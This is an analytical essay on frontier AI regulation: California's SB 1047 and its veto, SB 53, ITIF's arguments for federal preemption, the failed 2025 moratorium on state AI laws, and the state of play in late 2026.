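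Her other objections were to a state regulating AI at all. She feared that other states would follow with different rules, that AI companies would leave California or move abroad, and that the bill would duplicate the work of the federal AI Safety Institute and NIST. She also wrote that Wiener was wrong to think federal action unlikely. Eleven months later, however, Trump revoked the executive order behind the institute's and NIST's work, and Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law when California enacted one in 2025.

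The point about relocation was weak even at the time. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI*, the bill would have bound any company doing business in California that met its other conditions. A company that moved its head office to Texas would still have been covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Sunny Gandhi, who worked for Encode Justice, one of the bill's three co-sponsoring groups, likewise rejected the idea that the bill would decide whether AI development stayed in the state in *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt* (2024). But if California can bind every company that sells there, it is effectively making rules for the whole country, which was Omaar's other complaint.

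### One training run under two versions of the bill

The California Legislature rewrote much of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) before passing it in late August. Suppose a developer with customers in California plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $150 million in cloud computing, and hopes to build the most capable model so far.

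| Stage | Text of February 2024 | Text of August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Decide whether it can certify the model as safe. It almost certainly can't, so it takes on the nine duties, including full shutdown and all covered guidance. It may not start if an unreasonable risk remains. | No certification. It secures the model, prepares to shut down the copies it controls, and publishes a redacted safety protocol. It only has to "consider" outside guidance. |
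| Before release | Test for hazardous capabilities. If it can't rule them out, add safeguards. No release if an unreasonable risk remains. | Assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep the test records, and take reasonable care over safeguards. No release if an unreasonable risk remains. |
| After release | Certify compliance to the Frontier Model Division every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and publish uniform prices. | Send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance, report incidents within 72 hours, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. |
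| Fine for a first violation | Up to 10 percent of development costs excluding labour, whether or not any harm results. | Up to 10 percent of computing costs, here $15 million, and only if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat. |

The August text is easier on the developer before training but subjects it to more outside scrutiny afterwards. If the same run cost only $80 million, the February text would still apply but the August text wouldn't, because the Legislature had added a second condition that the computing must cost more than $100 million. This condition made little difference in 2024, when Encode Justice estimated that any run above 10^26 operations would cost at least that much, but it would have exempted more developers as computing got cheaper. That would have protected startups, but only the Legislature, not state officials, could have lowered the dollar figure if cheap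 models became dangerous.

Most of the changes came in two rounds. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed with critics, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that it was confusing to ask developers to assess a model "before it exists". The committee eliminated the certification option. This removed what Omaar had objected to, but not in the way she would have liked, because every covered developer now had to follow the full procedure. The committee also limited the shutdown duty for modified copies to those the developer controls, and an August amendment applied the same limit to the model itself.

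The committee insisted that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". That was not quite accurate for the June version, which from 2028 would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. It became accurate in August, when the Legislature replaced the certificate with a yearly audit that developers did not have to pass before release.

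Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another co-sponsor of the bill, listed the second round of amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. These amendments removed the perjury clause, so the bill no longer created any criminal liability. They replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty to take "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases. They also abolished the Frontier Model Division, but the existing Government Operations Agency took over its power to adjust the compute threshold, write safety guidance and regulate auditors. The Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve those rules, grew from five members to nine.

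The Legislature addressed nearly all of Omaar's drafting objections. It dropped the "similar general capability" test, the certification before training, the perjury clause and the duty to implement all covered guidance, and it narrowed the shutdown duty to what a developer could do. The data-centre duties remained almost unchanged. Her objection to state action also still applied, although the final bill did not apply where federal law preempted it, and the state's safety guidance had to be consistent with NIST's.

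The final bill also had a problem that her article doesn't mention. A company that modified someone else's model would have become legally responsible for it only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations on further training, nearly a third of the minimum for the original. The Assembly committee compared this threshold with leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after further training on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The original developer would therefore have had to take reasonable care against a very wide range of changes by other people, and the committee admitted that it wasn't clear this was possible.

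### The vote and the veto

The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the final bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Wiener mainly replied to critics that the bill would bind only a handful of developers and that its duties were modelled on what leading companies already did. There was good evidence for the second point, since seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release and protect the weights. The dispute was largely over whether to make such promises enforceable.

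Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main reasons. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

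The second reason closely resembles Castro's principle that government should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology, and it has the same weakness. A model could help somebody make a biological weapon even if most customers use it to draft emails. The first reason fits less well with Omaar's article. She had attacked the clause that extended the bill to models trained with less computing power. The Legislature removed that clause, and Newsom then objected that the bill covered only the largest models.

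Castro welcomed the veto the same day in ITIF's *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024). He said that California had avoided "a potentially devastating blow to its tech sector" and that the bill's safety measures "lacked an evidence-based foundation". Newsom had also asked for more evidence. The complaint about evidence is fair for the fine-tuning threshold, but much less so for testing and security measures that the companies had endorsed. It is hard to see how the final bill could have devastated the tech sector, since it applied only to developers spending over $100 million on computing for a model, or over $10 million on modifying one. Castro's statement doesn't mention the amendments.

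The veto gave ITIF the outcome it wanted, but Newsom rejected two of its central positions, that rules should generally follow demonstrated harm and that states should leave frontier AI to Congress. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. Castro called the suggestion of a California-only approach "misguided" and wanted Congress to preempt future state laws.

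Wiener pointed out that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, given the researchers who had helped write it. Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats may appear quickly. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, the third co-sponsor, blamed the tech industry's influence.

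### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). SB 53 became law that autumn, and in October Omaar reviewed it for the Center.

Omaar explains in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* that the law applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must disclose basic facts about new models, such as their intended uses, and report catastrophic safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours when lives are in danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and maintain anonymous channels for whistleblowers. The attorney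 general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Omaar liked much of this. She called incident reporting "vital" because it lets regulators learn from real failures, and whistleblower protection "simple and effective". She preferred letting companies publish their own frameworks to SB 1047's yearly audits of compliance with what she called "rigid safety mandates". That comparison isn't quite fair, because SB 1047 also had developers write their own protocols. SB 1047 had included incident reporting and whistleblower protection from the start, but she mentioned neither in her 2024 article. Either she came to value them later or that article was one-sided.

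She argued that the revenue threshold penalises companies for their size instead of their risk, which is consistent with Castro's view that rules should treat firms equally. She also argued that the compute threshold misses smaller models that are still capable, and she would replace it with "capability-based criteria" that could change over time. But the clause she had called unintelligible in 2024 was a clumsy attempt to set such criteria. Her two articles are compatible if somebody can write a capability test that developers understand in advance. She doesn't propose one, and until someone does, developers can at least tell whether they have crossed a crude numerical threshold.

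Her verdict depended instead on who had passed the law. She wrote that the same provisions could have been "a net positive step" if Congress had passed them, but that their passage by a state "changes the calculus entirely". She argued that no version of the law could foster innovation nationally, because state action fragments the market and so harms innovation "by definition".

She objected to SB 53, then, overwhelmingly because it was a state law. By contrast, most of her objections to the February version of SB 1047 would have applied equally to a federal law, and she still disliked its audits in 2025. But her later argument implies that she would not have supported the bill even if California had fixed all of those problems. In the same article, she briefly criticized the content of a Virginia proposal, which she thought would turn accountability into "a paperwork exercise" by routing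 everything through a single authority.

The phrase "by definition" is too strong. Whether a state law does more harm than good depends on how much other states' rules differ from it, how much compliance costs, and how much the law improves safety. Omaar's prediction that the states will diverge, as they did on privacy, is plausible, but she doesn't estimate the cost.

She also argues that a state can't manage catastrophic risk properly because its regulators "cannot compel developers beyond their borders". This is hard to reconcile with her claim, a few paragraphs earlier, that AI companies must comply with the rules of every state they operate in, wherever they are based. That claim seems more accurate for large developers, which sell nationwide, and it undermines her 2024 warning that companies would relocate to escape California's rules. Her point about borders is stronger for misuse,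 because California can make a developer report an incident but has little power over someone in another state who uses the model to attack a target there.

Supporters of SB 53 described it as a bridge until Congress acts, since the law explicitly allows for federal preemption. Omaar replied that it makes a federal deal less likely because Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz will treat California's law as the leftmost position in the debate and negotiate away from it. That could happen, but her only evidence is Cruz's opposition to any national framework that follows California's approach. Companies that already have to comply with SB 53 might find a similar federal law easy to accept.

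## Why did ITIF want Congress to override state AI laws?

In 2025 the Center supported two ways of overriding state AI laws. One was to replace them with national standards, which is what the Carnegie Endowment means by preemption. A developer would then follow a single federal rule on reporting safety incidents, for example, and California couldn't add its own. The other was a moratorium, under which Congress would stop states from enforcing their AI laws but wouldn't have to write any rules, so the developer might have no incident-reporting rule to follow. A moratorium is legally a form of preemption too, as the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains.

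House Republicans put a moratorium in their budget bill in May 2025. With some exceptions, it would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years, according to the text in Tom's Hardware's *GOP sneaks 10-year halt to State-driven AI regulation into budget bill*. It covered both existing and new laws, and applied to far more than frontier models. For instance, California would probably have had to stop enforcing its requirement that health-care providers tell patients when they use generative AI to communicate with them.

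### What Atkinson signed

Atkinson came closest to addressing this question in ITIF's *A Techno-Economic Agenda for the Next Administration*, a list of 82 recommendations that he published with Castro and two other colleagues in June 2024. The agenda urged the next president to support preemption of state digital laws, because complying with them is expensive and consumers' rights vary from state to state. It proposed a bipartisan commission to draft the legislation, which could cover areas such as e-commerce, digital taxes, content regulation and children's online safety. It also recommended a federal privacy law that would override state ones and give consumers some basic rights.

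The agenda doesn't mention state AI laws, even though Omaar had attacked SB 1047 four months earlier. Its recommendation on AI regulation covers federal and foreign rules. Under it, the president would avoid rules that limit innovation, set up "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies and regulators design rules together, and build international support against the approach of the EU and the United Nations. The agenda's reasons for preempting state digital laws would also apply to AI, and its list of examples is open-ended. But the privacy proposal would have replaced state laws with a federal one, so it is poor evidence that Atkinson wanted a moratorium on state AI laws without a federal law to replace them.

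Atkinson seems likely to have favoured preempting state AI laws, but his later essays don't settle the matter. According to ITIF's summary, his September 2026 essay on regulatory policy argues that the US regulatory state has become "a major headwind" for industries competing with China, and that incremental reform won't be enough. In October he blamed "conflicting rulebooks", among other things, for helping China win. That sounds like the argument against a patchwork of state laws, but ITIF's summary mentions neither AI nor the states, and federal agencies can have conflicting rulebooks too. Castro and Omaar made the detailed case for preemption.

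### The Center's argument

In *Congress Should Preempt Onslaught of State AI Laws*, Castro (2025) objected to state laws that affect how companies build and sell AI across the country, such as Colorado's requirement that companies developing or deploying high-risk AI systems take steps to minimise harm. He was happy to leave other subjects to the states, such as AI in public schools, local government and election communications. He argued that if every state has its own rules for testing, deploying and labelling models, it becomes "nearly impossible to operate at a national scale", while China pursues a single national strategy.

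State legislators had introduced more than 550 AI bills by March 2025. Castro also argued that the few researchers and startups who understand the technology can't advise on all of them, and he expected the quality of the resulting laws to suffer. This seems right, and it is a reason to worry about the number of bills even if most never pass.

Castro explained his economic reasoning most clearly in a second article that month, *Fragmented AI Laws Will Slow Federal IT Modernization in the US*. AI systems are expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each additional user, so anything that shrinks the market raises the average cost. If a product costs $10 million to develop and has a million users, the development cost is $10 per user. If the company then withdraws from states with a fifth of those users, it rises to $12.50. Castro argued that higher costs would hurt federal agencies because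 they buy much of their technology from the commercial market. He had a procedural reason to stress this point. Senate rules limit what can go into a budget bill, and he needed to show that the moratorium belonged in one.

But Castro recognised that companies could instead design their products to satisfy the strictest state. They would then keep the whole market. Much of the cost of compliance would be fixed, so a large company could spread it over all its users. The reasoning therefore works best for small firms, which have fewer users. Castro similarly warned that differing state rules favour companies with large compliance teams.

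His main example was facial recognition. He thought its developers would have struggled to improve it if every state had set different standards from the start. However, Illinois has had a strict biometric data law since 2008, and ITIF's own 2022 report on privacy laws counted five states with such laws by 2021. Developers improved the technology anyway. The same report gives good evidence that state laws can burden companies. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the Illinois law, and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI left the state. Still, these burdens came from one strict law, not from differences between states. If Congress had copied the Illinois law, it would have made the country's rules uniform but spread the burdens nationwide.

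Omaar endorsed the moratorium on 13 May 2025, the day a House committee took up the text. In *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness*, she wrote that the most powerful AI policy Congress could enact was "restraint". She argued that a pause would give Congress room to set a national direction, and that existing laws were already flexible enough to govern AI, so the country could avoid "unnecessary new rules". The second reason weakens the first, because Congress has little need for that room if existing laws are enough. Castro leaned towards the first reason, but he too wanted only narrow federal laws against specific harms, such as the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly share AI-generated sexual abuse material.

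Similarly, the comparison with China's centralised strategy supports having one set of national rules, but a moratorium alone wouldn't have provided them.

### Where the trillion-dollar figure comes from

Castro's 2025 articles don't estimate what differing AI laws would cost. ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) gives a well-known figure for privacy laws, comparing 50 separate state laws with one national law. The figure comes from a regression in ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, and whether it should be applied to AI depends partly on that method.

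ITIF's researchers counted how many of 15 types of privacy restriction each state had passed between 2003 and 2021. They added other states' restrictions to each state's score at a reduced weight, which was higher for states with large consumer and advertising industries. They then multiplied each state's score by a measure of how heavily each industry relied on software, and compared the result with industry profits. One additional restriction was associated with a 0.39 percent fall in profits. California's 2018 privacy law added ten restrictions, so they estimated that it cost the state's businesses 3.9 percent of $1.19 trillion, or about $46 billion a year.

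To estimate the national cost, they imagined all 50 states passing privacy laws over 15 years, with ten restrictions in the strictest states, four in the middle group and two in the most lenient. By year 15, the laws would cost businesses $239 billion a year, $127 billion from their own states' laws and $112 billion from other states' laws. Out-of-state costs would already be $98 billion a year by year five, when 32 states would have laws. A decade of out-of-state costs at those rates comes to just over $1 trillion.

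The saving from a single federal law would depend on how strict it was. ITIF's scenario doesn't include a federal law, though the headline presents that trillion as the saving from one. By a rough calculation from ITIF's figures, a federal law as strict as California's, with ten restrictions, would cost businesses nationwide about $310 billion a year if costs rose in proportion to restrictions, as they do in the model. That is more than the patchwork would cost. A federal law with four restrictions would cost about $124 billion, which is close to what the headline implies, and one with two would cost about $62 billion. Much of the saving therefore comes from having fewer restrictions, not just from having the same ones everywhere.

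The model, as ITIF describes it, also can't measure conflict between laws because it adds up restrictions without measuring how much they differ. Fifty identical laws would appear to cost as much as fifty equally strict laws that contradicted each other. The regression shows a correlation between restrictions and lower profits after some adjustments, which isn't enough to establish that one caused the other.

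Little of this applies to AI. Privacy laws affect almost any sizeable company with customer records, whereas SB 53 affects a small number of developers. Colorado's law is a closer comparison because it also covers companies that use AI systems, but its duties differ from those in privacy laws, and there is no way to convert one type of restriction into the other. The privacy study makes it plausible that state laws impose costs on businesses in other states, but it doesn't estimate those costs for AI.

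### How the moratorium failed

The House passed the budget bill in May with the moratorium in it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the measure, told the committee he hoped it wouldn't need to last the full ten years, according to DLA Piper. In the Senate, supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted generally applicable laws, cut it to five years and tied it to states' acceptance of new federal broadband money, according to the legal research group LawAI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated the five-year compromise and then dropped it, as Alvarez (2025) describes in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.

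On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Its opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, while the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association supported it. In ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), Castro called the vote "a major setback for U.S. leadership in AI" and asked Congress to try again with a standalone bill.

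House Republicans considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn, but their majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the bill wasn't the best place for it, Reason (2025) reported. President Trump then tried to bypass Congress by signing an order in December directed at "burdensome" state laws. A leaked draft had already shown that his administration wanted to use executive powers against state laws, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state statute, so it couldn't replace the law Castro wanted.

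### Would a pause have helped?

Many critics objected that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with. An open letter quoted in ITPro's *A decade-long ban on AI laws is a "terrible idea"* called the choice between many state laws and one federal law a "false choice", because there was no comprehensive federal law. In the collection *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, the conservative Institute for Family Studies warned that the moratorium would override state bans on pornographic deepfakes, including those of children.

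Castro and Omaar replied that laws on matters such as consumer safety and discrimination already apply to AI. This is true of many harms. A lender that discriminates illegally can't escape liability by blaming its software, and the Senate's exemption for generally applicable laws would have preserved much of this protection. But existing law doesn't include everything the Center itself considered useful. A few months after the vote, Omaar called the incident reporting in SB 53 "vital", but California couldn't have enforced it under the House text. The Take It Down Act also suggests that existing law had gaps, since Castro praised Congress for filling one.

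People disagreed about whether companies could cope with differing state laws. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at NYU, argues that California's privacy law and Illinois's biometric law set statewide standards "without derailing innovation". Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, partly agreed. He called the patchwork of privacy laws "not ideal" but "manageable", because the states had adopted similar concepts, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. His concession is more credible because OpenAI had an interest in fewer state rules. But Rossen doubted that AI laws would converge in the same way, and thought a patchwork of frontier regulations would be "really damaging". Some state officials shared the worry. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, wanted Congress to preempt laws like his own state's and endorsed the idea of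 a moratorium, as Thierer told a House hearing.

The number of bills is a weak measure of this burden because companies don't have to comply with bills that fail. Omaar cited more than a thousand AI bills introduced in 2025, but 38 states passed only about 100 measures that year, according to Reason. A supporter of preemption can fairly respond that one law in a large state may matter more than fifty minor ones, but that argument requires counting the broad laws that bind companies nationwide, which Castro and Omaar didn't do.

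I think the main question is whether a pause would have made Congress more or less likely to pass a federal law. An essay in Lawfare that favoured federal rules acknowledged that state lawmakers had justified their bills by "the probability of congressional inaction". Castro argued that the moratorium would give Congress "the space to craft a single, consistent framework". But Congress could already have passed a federal law overriding the state ones at any time. State laws also gave AI companies a reason to accept new federal duties in exchange for uniformity, and ten years without those laws would have made that reason much weaker. Omaar worried that state laws harden positions in Congress, so a pause might not have delayed a federal law, but the companies' incentives make a delay more likely than Castro allowed.

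State legislators also objected, in a letter to Congress on 3 June 2025. Longe and Barkley (2025), who supported preemption, counted 260 signatories and accused the opponents of "protecting turf". One signatory was Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic member of Virginia's House of Delegates. She retired from the legislature in May 2026, and ITIF (2026) announced on 1 June that she was joining as associate director of AI policy. She may not have changed her mind, since someone can oppose a moratorium and still support a federal standard. Soon after joining, she welcomed a House draft that would regulate the most powerful systems. Her appointment suggests that ITIF didn't require its staff to support the 2025 moratorium.

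Evidence on how regulation affects innovation partly supports both sides. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) find that studies of EU technology regulation have mixed results, but that uncertainty about the rules more consistently discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. Fifty state legislatures can create such uncertainty, but so can repeated attempts to suspend their laws, because companies then don't know whether to prepare to comply.

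### Where things stood in December 2026

The White House again asked Congress to override state AI laws in March 2026. Its National Policy Framework called for a unified national approach but imposed no binding obligations, according to BISI's *US AI Framework and the Politics of Deregulation*. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that Republicans were divided over how far Congress should go.

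By June, Blackburn was reportedly negotiating a trade in which the White House would get preemption and she would get bills on children's online safety and digital replicas of people. Ash Johnson responded for ITIF that Congress had made "a mistake" when it dropped the moratorium, and that it should pass preemption "on its own" rather than with the other bills, which she considered flawed. She repeated the argument that existing laws were flexible enough. Her position was closer to Omaar's case for restraint than to Castro's promise of a new framework. Her proposal was also politically difficult, because a bill that offered opponents nothing in return would have needed votes from many of the senators who had just voted 99–1 to drop the moratorium.

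By 16 November, ITIF's tone was a little more conciliatory. A blog post listed on its *Artificial Intelligence* page recommended "sensible safeguards" and investment in research, infrastructure and training. But Congress was moving away from the Center's position on preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. None had become law by 4 December, and none would override stronger state laws.

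Meanwhile, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, whereas New York gives them 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). On these points, a large developer can satisfy all three states by meeting the shortest deadline and hiring an auditor, though that costs more than following one lenient law.
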